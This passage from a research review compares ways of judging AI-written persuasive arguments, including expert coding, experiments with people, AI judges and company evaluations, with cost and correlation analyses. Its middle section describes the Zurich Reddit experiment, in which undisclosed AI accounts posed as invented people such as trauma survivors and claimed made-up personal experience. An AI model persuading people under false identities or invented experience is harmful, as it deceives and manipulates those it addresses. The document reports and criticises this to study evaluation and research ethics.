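Yang and colleagues don't separate experts from other human evaluators, so their figures give only an upper limit for expert evaluation. Human evaluation of any kind appeared in 43% of papers in 2025, less than half the share for automatic metrics.

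The gap of three percentage points between human evaluation and AI judges is too small to be sure about. In a sample of 110 papers, the models' final answers on whether a paper used human evaluation matched human readers' answers 90% of the time. The errors were mostly false positives, so the 43% may be somewhat too high, but it would still be an upper limit on expert evaluation.

Dialogue, translation, summarisation and question answering account for 78% of the papers. Evaluators can compare a translation with the original, but they have nothing similar to compare a persuasive argument with. Researchers may therefore depend on human judgement more often when they study persuasion, so the percentages don't apply directly to persuasion research.

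The method might carry over better. A team could collect every paper on AI-written persuasion, regardless of method, and have models record how each paper's arguments were judged. People would need to check a sample of the records, and the questions would have to distinguish trained specialists from crowd workers, and ratings of arguments from measured attitude change. This would show how common expert coding is, which none of the existing surveys can do.

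### What developers and regulators use

AI companies use a mixture of approaches in their published tests of their own models. Anthropic measured attitude change in its 2024 experiment. In Google DeepMind's tests from the same year, which Bozdag and colleagues describe, people talked with a model that tried to get them to donate money, take a suspicious action on a computer or believe something false. Most of these tests measure whether the model changes what a person does or believes.

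OpenAI has used four main tests. In two of them, MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, the model tries to manipulate another model. In the other two, people judge text. For the ChangeMyView test, OpenAI took posts from the forum, along with replies that had persuaded someone, and had its models write their own replies. People then scored both. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a human one, so 50% means the two are equal. In the last test, people see two models' arguments for the same position and choose the more persuasive.

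The ChangeMyView test is the closest of these to expert coding, but Bozdag and colleagues call the people who judged the replies only human annotators, and don't suggest that they were social psychologists or used a codebook. The human replies had changed a real person's mind, but the test measures only how persuasive the replies seem to the annotators.

OpenAI originally treated persuasion as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked risks. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. OpenAI may have revised the framework again since then. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted two of OpenAI's persuasion tests, MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, for their comparison in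 October 2026.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. Experts could judge whether a model's writing looks capable of this, but the threshold is defined by an effect on people, so a high score for rhetoric wouldn't be enough to show that a model had crossed it.

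The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, also covers manipulation. Companies that sign it and provide the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Dementaviciute and colleagues still described this commitment as current in October 2026. The Code doesn't require expert coding, or any other single method, to test persuasiveness. A company could use experiments, simulations or expert judgement, as long as its evaluation met the Code's general standards.

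### A verdict for each literature

| Literature | Is expert coding the most common approach? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with people on AI persuasion | No. Researchers usually measure participants' opinions or ask how persuasive a message seems | Firm, though partly true by definition, because these studies recruit participants. Which of the two measures is more common is uncertain |
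| Computational research on argument quality | Probably not. Human annotation is standard, but crowd workers and other non-specialists supply much of it | Moderate. It rests on well-known datasets, not a full count |
| Text generation in general | No. Automatic metrics are far ahead | Firm for the four conferences up to 2025, but few of the papers are likely to be about persuasion |
| Fully automated tests of persuasiveness | No, because these tests use no human coders | Certain, by definition |
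| Tests published by AI companies | Apparently not. They use participants, human raters and simulations | Moderate, because companies may not publish all their tests |
| All research on AI-written arguments together | Unknown, but probably not | Weak, because no survey covers every method |

The answer in the last row is "probably not" because a "yes" would require more studies that rely on expert coding than experiments with participants, and there were already dozens of those experiments by 2024. Most of the coding studies would also have to be missing from a survey of more than 150 articles that had no rule excluding them. This is possible, especially if they appear in journals that computer scientists rarely cite, but nobody has yet located them.

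## Why have experts judge arguments instead of testing them on people?

Most reasons for having experts judge arguments are reasons for not running an experiment. They also apply to using crowd workers or AI judges, which usually costs less, so a good reason for choosing experts has to explain why they are better than these substitutes.

### Cost and speed

Researchers often complain about the cost of studies with people, but they don't usually turn to experts as a result. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* calls such studies costly, slow and ethically difficult, and proposes fully automated tests instead. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, make a similar complaint to justify using simulated persuadees. They object to the cost of human annotators as well as participants, and that objection also applies to expert coders. It is therefore an inference that researchers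 choose experts to save money, and a worked budget only partly supports it.

Suppose three experts each code the same 200 arguments of 250 words, 40 from each of five models. Assume they earn $60 an hour, take 10 minutes per argument, and each spend 10 hours on training and a pilot. Each expert would work about 43 hours, and the total of 130 hours would cost $7,800. The hourly rate is the least certain assumption. De Wynter and Yuan's professional annotators started at $22 an hour, while the fundraisers in the donation experiment earned £140.

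The team would need six groups of participants for an experiment, one for each of the five models and one control group. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a pay rate of $16 an hour for online workers. At that rate, each participant would cost $2.13 if the study took six minutes and the recruitment website added a third to the bill. The number of participants comes from the earlier sample-size calculation for people who also give their opinion at the start.

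| Method | People | Hours of paid work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts code 200 arguments | 3 | 130 | $7,800 |
| Experiment to detect 6-point differences between models | 600 | 60 | $1,300 |
| Experiment to detect 2-point differences | 5,280 | 528 | $11,300 |
| Experiment to detect 1-point differences | 21,180 | 2,118 | $45,200 |

So the experiment is cheaper than the experts if the models differ a lot, but much more expensive if they barely differ. Some researchers pay participants less. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* reports paying £6 an hour, and at that rate the 2-point experiment would cost about £4,200. But ranking five models involves ten comparisons, and adjusting for that would require more participants.

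Experts can also score individual arguments for far less money. In the 2-point experiment, only 22 people read each argument, so the average for a single argument has a typical chance error of about 3 points. The team could therefore rank the models but not the arguments. Giving every argument its own 880 readers would take about 177,000 people and cost about $377,000, while the experts score all 200 arguments individually for the same $7,800.

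Expert coding costs less than testing arguments on people, but so do the other substitutes. Paying three online workers to judge each argument, at the experts' speed and the participants' rate of pay, would cost about $2,100. An AI judge would probably cost a few dollars.

Expert coding isn't clearly faster than testing people, either. Experts with little other work could finish 43 hours of coding in a fortnight, but specialists are usually busy. Schoenegger and colleagues planned their first quiz experiment for 1,050 people and ran it on a single day in February 2025. Field experiments are much slower. The one by Velez and colleagues took about 14 weeks from the first enrolments to the final survey.

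With large collections of text, researchers run out of expert time long before they run out of online participants. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) had two experts code 53 AI responses and 65 Reddit comments, then used their codes to check a language model, which coded 6,000 conversations. At 10 minutes per conversation, coding all 6,000 would have taken each expert 1,000 hours.

### Messages that could do harm

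Some messages, such as a recruitment appeal for a violent group, are dangerous to show to anyone. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) says realistic tests on people are often too expensive or "ethically infeasible", especially for harmful topics. It proposes measuring whether a model attempts to persuade rather than whether it succeeds.

Experts have an ethical advantage over crowds. Online workers who rate a recruitment appeal have to read it, just as participants would, and a study might need hundreds of them. Three specialists are a smaller group and better prepared for what they will read. This is an inference, and it doesn't favour experts over an AI judge, which exposes nobody to the appeal.

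The other ethical problem is consent. Telling people that someone is trying to persuade them can spoil the test, because it may make them more suspicious than usual. But if researchers don't tell them, they have no chance to refuse. A team linked to the University of Zurich chose not to tell its participants.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The short write-up *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members where users award deltas to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to join debates there without disclosing that the accounts were AI. Their stated aim was to study persuasion in ordinary life, since many earlier experiments had relied on paid volunteers who knew that researchers were observing them.

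A researcher had already presented the plan to an ethics committee at the university in April 2024, as one of four studies and the only one involving AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding, and the team posted AI-generated comments on ChangeMyView despite its ban on them.

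A program selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the chosen reply after a delay, usually less than an hour. The team says one of its researchers read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

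The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. Some of the accounts also posted as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts posing as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

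The team counted a comment as persuasive if it won a delta.

| Source of the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, forum style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The team randomly assigned posts only among the three AI conditions. The human figure came from the forum's ordinary comments, however hastily written, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. The team also excluded posts that their writers later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061, and the missing posters may have been easier or harder to persuade. A delta also doesn't show whether the poster found the argument convincing or believed an invented life story.

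The team first messaged the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). More than a month of argument followed, according to a magazine report archived by the AI Incident Database. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the importance of the topic justified breaking the rules. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded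 copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. One added that the moderators were happy to help researchers who asked first.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, according to the moderators, but at first defended publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish and apologised. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It also said that the researchers were responsible for the study and that the lead researcher had left the university in September 2024, before the study began.

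In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that research without consent can be acceptable if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the research. Researchers must afterwards explain what they did and let people withdraw their data. For the Reddit study, Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to run a study there. She thought the study probably did not count as low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

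Experts could have graded the comments without deceiving anyone, but this would not have counted as an alternative method because the team wanted to know whether strangers would change their minds.

### Experiments with consent

Researchers can often get consent without spoiling the test by withholding a detail. In the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, everyone had consented, but nobody knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. Schoenegger and colleagues told their quiz takers afterwards who had been persuading them and which answers were right. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, researchers recruited only people who had already agreed to take part in deceptive studies, then falsely told some of them that they were talking to a human.

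Researchers can test even some harmful messages on people. In the experiments for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned participants that what they read might not be accurate, and everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving.

Researchers can also use harmless stand-ins for real subjects. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* used invented candidates and algorithms for ethical reasons. But people have no loyalty to an invented politician, so their opinions of one are probably easier to change than their opinions of a real one.

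Consent could still affect the results. Participants in Velez and colleagues' field experiment knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive information, which the researchers acknowledge may have reduced the effect. But the warning doesn't seem to have made the stealth persuasion obvious. On a five-point scale, people who received the stealth persuasion rated the chatbot only 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them.

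Some messages are too dangerous to show people, even with a warning or correction, so researchers have to rely on experts or AI judges to assess them.

### What a code can explain

The deltas in the Zurich experiment measure how often the AI comments succeeded, but not what was in them. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments in the released archive. The AI disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93% of them, and in 73% it also conceded a point or agreed in part. It referred to outside sources in 75%. In 65% it claimed authority from personal experience, which it presumably made up, since a language model has none.

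A survey of the posters' opinions could not have produced these figures. They raise a more specific concern than a success rate does, because a forum could respond differently to invented experience than to good arguments.

The analysis has limits. Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI comments with human ones from earlier studies, not from the same discussions. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but they found it in only 24% of comments, making it the fifth most common of the eight biases they looked for. They also didn't link the codes to deltas, so their results don't show which tactics changed minds.

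Explanation is the best reason for coding arguments, but experts don't always have to do the coding. Jaidka and Ahmed used Llama 3.3. Two annotators then checked 400 of its labels for cognitive biases, the hardest part of the codebook, and found systematic mistakes, such as marking comments as biased when they only described someone else's bias. After the researchers rewrote the rules, the model's agreement with the two annotators was 0.895 and 0.920 (kappa), slightly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other (0.835). These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the new rules on the same sample where they had found the mistakes. Still, the model did most of the coding, and people were most useful for writing and correcting the rules.

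Experiments can also explain effects if researchers vary one feature at a time. The generic and personalised conditions in the Zurich experiment differed mainly in the information the models were given about the poster. The success rate was 17% in the generic condition and 18% in the personalised one, which suggests that the personal details added little.

### Scoring the same text again

Another team can recode the same text years later with the same codebook, but it can't repeat an experiment on an unchanged audience. If petrol prices doubled between two experiments on the city-centre charge, the same argument might work much better or worse the second time. A control group would show how the price rise had changed opinions of the charge, but the second team still couldn't test the argument on the audience as it was before the rise.

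Reproducibility may be one reason, but this is an inference from what researchers say about automated tests, not expert coding. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* praises automated tests as reproducible. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* uses the same persuadee and judge throughout, and it leaves out tournaments between models because each model's result would depend on which others take part.

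By this standard, an AI judge is better than an expert. The same model with the same settings will usually give an argument nearly the same score each time, while experts change how they score over time and eventually retire. Companies also withdraw models, but researchers can keep a copy of one that is free to download.

### Habit and training

Coding texts was a familiar research method long before language models existed. During the Second World War, the political scientist Harold Lasswell led a team in Washington that coded propaganda, and Bernard Berelson's 1952 textbook helped make content analysis a standard method. Social psychologists adapted the idea to conversation. In 1950 Robert Bales published a scheme in which observers sorted each remark in a group discussion into one of 12 categories. The judges who sorted readers' thoughts for Petty and Cacioppo did much the same job.

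Researchers in language processing needed people to label texts for a different reason, to give their programs examples to learn from. In the early 1990s, annotators for the Penn Treebank marked the grammar of millions of words of English. In 1996 the computational linguist Jean Carletta urged her colleagues to measure agreement between annotators with the kappa statistic, as content analysts already did. Others later used the same methods to label arguments. To describe how researchers typically evaluate arguments, Robinson and colleagues cite work from 2014 to 2016, before language models could write good ones.

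Researchers also adapt old codebooks to new uses. Jaidka and Ahmed took their categories for claims of authority from a 2011 scheme for coding discussions among Wikipedia editors. A team has good reason to reuse a codebook that has been tested and that reviewers accept.

The history gives only modest support to the inference that researchers use expert coding out of habit. Researchers trained in language processing could just as easily turn to crowd workers. Social psychologists learn both to code texts and to run experiments, and they mostly study AI persuasion with experiments.

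### When expert coding is the right choice

Expert coding is the right choice when the question is about the text and answering it requires specialist knowledge. Noels and colleagues describe research on whether language models can write stop-smoking messages that meet clinical standards. A clinician can judge that, but measuring changes in smokers' attitudes wouldn't settle it, because a message can persuade smokers and still be medically wrong. Experts are also worth paying to write a codebook, check a model's use of it, and judge messages that would be wrong to show to the public.

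Expert coding is convenient but not necessary when the question is how an audience will respond and the messages are safe to show. For example, researchers can test two arguments for a city-centre charge on residents. If they have 200 arguments and can't test them all, they could ask experts to choose the most promising ten and run an experiment on those. This works only if the experts can tell which arguments will change minds.

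## Do experts' judgements predict which arguments change minds?

Experts' judgements are a weak guide to which arguments change minds, according to evidence that comes almost entirely from messages written by people. In some studies, campaign professionals and academics are somewhat better than the public at forecasting which messages will work, and in others they are no better. Readers' ratings of persuasiveness poorly predict which of two messages has the larger effect. Researchers have hardly tested either kind of judgement on AI-written arguments.

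### Ratings and effects

An expert who predicts that an argument will persuade people is rating its perceived persuasiveness to others. Communication researchers have studied such ratings for decades, mostly with members of the target audience, because health campaigns want to choose an advert before they pay to run it.

The usual evidence for ratings is *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. They corrected this figure for unreliable questionnaires, so the correlation in the raw answers was weaker. They concluded that ratings are useful for planning campaigns, but left open whether finding a message persuasive leads people to agree with it or agreeing with it leads them to find it persuasive.

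In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe examined whether the better-rated of two messages also has the larger effect. It did in 58% of 151 pairs. With that many pairs, the typical chance error is about 4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to about 66%. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' ranking by rating and their ranking by effect was −0.05.

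*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes research from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers asked people to rate a large number of short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. They then tested four messages in experiments. All four made people more willing to follow public health advice than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity looked better at first, but its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions.

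### People who like a message may already agree with it

O'Keefe objects that the correlation of 0.41 compares people rather than messages, so it can't show whether higher-rated messages change more minds.

Suppose eight residents each read one of the two arguments for the city-centre charge. They rate how persuasive it is from 0 to 100, then rate their support for the charge on the same scale.

| | Ratings of the argument | Support for the charge afterwards |
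|---|---|---|
| Four readers of A | 90, 70, 50, 30 (average 60) | 80, 60, 40, 20 (average 50) |
| Four readers of B | 80, 60, 40, 20 (average 50) | 85, 65, 45, 25 (average 55) |

Ratings and support have a correlation of 0.95 across the eight people. But argument A has the better ratings, while argument B's readers end up more supportive. If the two groups started out alike, a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the less persuasive argument.

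The high correlation could come entirely from opinions the residents held before they read anything. Similarly, a smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit as planned, while a committed smoker dismisses the same advert and keeps smoking. Their ratings would predict who quits even if the advert affected neither of them. O'Keefe cites studies of messages about tobacco, drugs and HIV in which people already inclined to follow the advice rated the messages more highly.

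*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* argues that judging a message to be effective helps cause persuasion. In two surveys about frightening health messages, with 202 and 204 people, statistical models in which perceived effectiveness came first fitted the data better than models with the reverse order. If that is right, a message that more people find persuasive should persuade more people. But both surveys measured everything at one time, so they can't easily rule out that earlier opinions caused both the perceived effectiveness and the apparent persuasion. Direct comparisons between messages are better evidence, and in those, ratings have predicted persuasion poorly.

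Experts have a further disadvantage because they often don't belong to the audience. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, 195 people rated messages promoting colorectal cancer screening. Participants under 50, who were not the target audience, rated the messages too low. Ratings also became too high as participants judged the reactions of more abstract groups of people. An expert outside the audience who scores an argument's likely effect on "the public" could make both errors. These errors won't affect the ranking of arguments if they shift every score by the same amount, but they could if, say, an expert without a car underrates only the arguments that appeal to drivers.

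### What a correlation is worth

A correlation is hard to interpret on its own, but a simple formula converts it into the chance of choosing correctly. Suppose an expert's scores for a set of arguments have a correlation of r with the arguments' true effects. If scores and effects are jointly normal, which roughly means that they form an oval cloud on a graph, the chance of picking the better of two random arguments is:

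probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The formula comes from comparing the difference between the two arguments' scores with the difference between their effects. The expert is right whenever the two differences have the same sign.

All possible pairs of arguments can be plotted as points on a graph by their differences in score and effect, with the graph rescaled so that the cloud of points is round. One line through the centre separates positive differences in score from negative ones, and another does the same for differences in effect. If r is 0, the lines cross at right angles. Both differences are then positive in a quarter of the cloud and negative in the opposite quarter, so the expert is right half the time. As r rises from 0, each of these two wedges widens by arcsin(r), and together they cover the share of the cloud given by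 the formula.

A campaign with 200 arguments and the budget to test only ten needs experts who can find good candidates, even if they misjudge which argument is stronger in some pairs. Suppose the true effects of the 200 arguments have a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0–100 scale. The top ten of 200 normally distributed scores average about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the experts' ten should beat ten random arguments by an expected 2.04 × r × 2 points, where r is the correlation between the experts' ratings and the true effects.

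| Correlation across arguments | Chance of picking the better of two | Average advantage of the top ten out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.4 points |
| 0.25 | 58% | 1.0 points |
| 0.40 | 63% | 1.6 points |
| 0.80 | 80% | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 100% | 4.1 points |

An expert whose judgements had a correlation of 0.40 with measured attitude change would still choose the worse of two arguments more than a third of the time. The same expert would be quite useful for drawing up a shortlist, because an extra 1.6 points is a lot when a typical AI-written policy message in the experiments by Bai and colleagues moved people by 2 to 4 points.

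O'Keefe's 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, but the average across the 35 studies suggests that the true figure could be close to zero. For the shortlist, the ratings would add a point per argument if the correlation were 0.25 and nothing if it were zero.

### How noise hides a good forecaster

Researchers never observe an argument's true effect. They estimate it from a sample of readers, and the chance error in that estimate makes every forecaster look worse. If the errors are random, then:

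observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between arguments:

reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of chance errors)

In the budget for comparing five models, 22 people read each argument, and the typical chance error for a single argument was about 3.2 points. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the measured effects is 2² / (2² + 3.2²), or 0.28. An expert whose scores correlate at 0.40 with the true effects would then correlate at only 0.40 × √0.28, or 0.21, with the measured effects.

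| Readers per argument | Reliability | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.40 | Pairs that a perfect forecaster would appear to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 220 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 85% |
| 880 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 92% |

With 22 readers per argument, somebody who knew every true effect would still appear to misjudge a third of the pairs. In some of the pairs that count against ratings in O'Keefe's review, the ratings may have been right and the experiment wrong. Noise explains the average correlation of −0.05 less convincingly, because it shrinks a positive correlation towards zero but doesn't, on average, make it negative.

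Researchers can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of reliability. This requires knowing how much the true effects vary, and according to *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, studies with only a few messages give highly uncertain estimates of that variation. Combining studies doesn't solve the problem, because differences between their audiences and questions get mixed up with differences between messages. A good test of experts therefore needs many messages in one experiment, with the same kind of people answering the same questions.

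### Political professionals

The study of campaign professionals mentioned earlier comes close to that design. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested 172 real messages about 21 issues, including student debt and border security, from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. In one message, a group that wants to legalise cannabis told readers that 66% of Americans agreed with it.

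The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to see either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked their opinions. Separately, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions of the messages' effects, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442. According to Yale University, 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Practitioners who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better than the others, and neither did the most experienced.

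Noise probably accounts for some of this, since each message had at most about 390 readers on average. But noise affects practitioners' and the public's scores in the same proportion, so if practitioners had been much better, some of their lead should still have shown.

Practitioners may have done poorly partly because they rarely find out whether they were right. A consultant whose candidate wins can't tell which leaflet helped, or whether any of them did. Some campaigns do run experiments, but those haven't produced reliable rules either. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed campaigns' own tests of 617 adverts. Common theories about what makes an advert persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ones worked, and how useful they were depended on the context.

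A review of 1,149 studies found the same pattern in health and other persuasive messages. It covered 30 standard choices in message design. The option that was better on average had only a small advantage, with a typical correlation of about 0.10, and could easily do worse in any particular message. Even an expert who knew perfectly which options work better on average would have little basis for judging which of two competent arguments is more persuasive.

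### Academics

Academics have a somewhat better record than practitioners, although most of the studies cover academics in general and not social psychologists in particular.

The most favourable result comes from *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024), which compared 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people with 75 effects measured in an experiment. The experiment tested, on 32,059 people, ways to reduce hostility between Americans of different parties, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Academics and practitioners both forecast the effects better than the public did.

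Academics recognised more of the interventions that didn't work, and practitioners recognised more of those that did. Suppose 20 of 50 interventions work. A cautious forecaster might predict that 12 will work and be right about ten, while an optimistic one predicts that 30 will work and is right about 18. A campaign that must spend its money without further testing would prefer the cautious forecaster. The optimist is more useful for choosing which interventions to test in an experiment, because the experiment can identify the failures, but an effective intervention left off the list would go untested.

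*Politicizing mask-wearing* is closer to the question about arguments because all its interventions were messages. The study asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the results, and both expert groups were again more accurate than laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects. Accuracy depended partly on expecting smaller effects, so the experts' lead doesn't show that they were better at ranking the seven messages.

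Someone who always predicts a tiny effect can be accurate about effect sizes but useless for choosing between arguments. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) used this kind of forecaster as a benchmark for 640 professional behavioural scientists, who had predicted the results of experiments in five studies. The scientists' predictions were consistently no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and were often worse.

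The same distinction affects the results of *Predicting Experimental Results*, a study of 15 ways to motivate people to work harder at a task. The average forecast of 208 academics correlated at 0.77 with the actual results, which by the formula above would be enough to pick the better of two treatments 78% of the time. But Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the study, points out that the academics' advantage over other groups depended on the measure. Professors' forecasts were off by an average of 169 points, undergraduates' by 187 and online workers' by 271, while random guesses would have been off by about 416. But experts and non-experts ranked the treatments about equally well.

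In that study, 96% of individual forecasters were less accurate than the academics' average forecast. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* found something similar with 863 academics who forecast the effects of policies and programmes, such as psychotherapy and training. A single academic picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, but the average forecast of 30 academics did so 86% of the time. If the formula applies, these rates correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.90.

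But averaging doesn't remove errors that experts share. If every expert overrates arguments with a tidy structure, a panel of 30 will overrate them too. Policies may also be easier to tell apart than arguments, because psychotherapy and job training differ in more ways than two 250-word texts about the same road charge. The 86% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for arguments, but it still suggests that panels of three coders are too small for this purpose.

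A larger panel costs more. Having 30 experts spend 10 minutes on each of 200 arguments, at $60 an hour, would cost $60,000, which is more than the cost of the experiment that could detect a one-point difference between five models. One-minute forecasts would reduce the cost to $6,000.

It isn't clear which experts should be asked to judge arguments. *Forecasting Social Science* describes 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which already had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. On this evidence, a social psychologist who specialises in persuasion may forecast an argument's effect no better than an economist.

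### Forecasts about AI-written arguments

The nearest thing to a test of academic expertise on AI-written text is a prediction of how four strategies would rank in effectiveness. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against people's existing opinions on immigration in one experiment and on teachers' political views in schools in another, with about 1,800 Americans in each.

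Two leading theories of persuasion supplied the prediction. One holds that a message works better if the writer adapts it to the reader. The other, the elaboration likelihood model, suggests that people change their minds more, and for longer, if they think hard about good arguments, which a conversation should encourage. The researchers therefore registered the following order in advance, from the smallest effect to the largest:

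1. A single generic message.
2. A single message tailored to what the person had said about themselves.
3. A six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly.
4. A six-turn conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

All four changed people's attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so the predicted order could still be correct if the differences are smaller than that.

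This counts against using theory to choose between strategies, but it doesn't test whether experts can grade arguments. Argyle and colleagues kept argument quality similar across the four strategies so that only the delivery would differ. An expert coding the texts would have had little reason to prefer one strategy's arguments to another's.

Early research on AI persuasion often relied on readers' opinions of the messages instead of measuring attitude change. Bai and colleagues gave this as a reason for their own experiments, noting that the messages people like are often the ones that persuade, but that making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive.

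Debt collection offers a more objective measure of success, the amount of money recovered. In *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write replies for a commercial bank's automated phone calls, based on what human collectors had said in real calls. Experts reviewed and edited the replies. The bank then replaced its old replies with these in a month-long test of about 600,000 calls, and the share of debt it recovered improved by 0.5%.

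Luo and colleagues also asked seven debt collection experts to choose the best of three replies in 52 conversations. When a debtor's salary hadn't arrived, for example, one reply might suggest borrowing from friends or family while another threatened to freeze their credit card. The experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41, but the team treated their most popular choice as the correct answer when it tested its AI judges. A small language model trained to imitate a larger model's ratings picked that answer in 58% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing.

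The repayments and the experts' choices come from separate parts of the project. The phone test compared two collections of replies, so it can't show whether the replies experts preferred brought in more money than the ones they rejected. The bank could find out by randomly choosing between the experts' favourite and another suitable reply on each call, then comparing repayments. It could also train a scoring program on those repayments and test whether the program or the experts chose better replies. With hundreds of thousands of calls a month, the bank would soon have enough data to detect a small difference.

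### The missing study

None of these studies compared social psychologists' scores for AI-written arguments with how much each argument changed readers' attitudes. Such a comparison may exist, but without it, the evidence on whether experts can predict persuasiveness comes from human-written messages and from forecasts about other things, such as policies.

The study would be expensive, but not unusually so. Researchers could have several models write 200 arguments of similar length, ten for each of 20 policies. Ten social psychologists would then independently answer two questions about each argument: how good it is, and by how many points it will raise public support for the policy. The questions need to be separate because an expert may think an argument is poor and still expect it to work. Campaign professionals, ordinary readers and an AI judge would answer the same questions, and the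 researchers would record all the answers before the experiment began.

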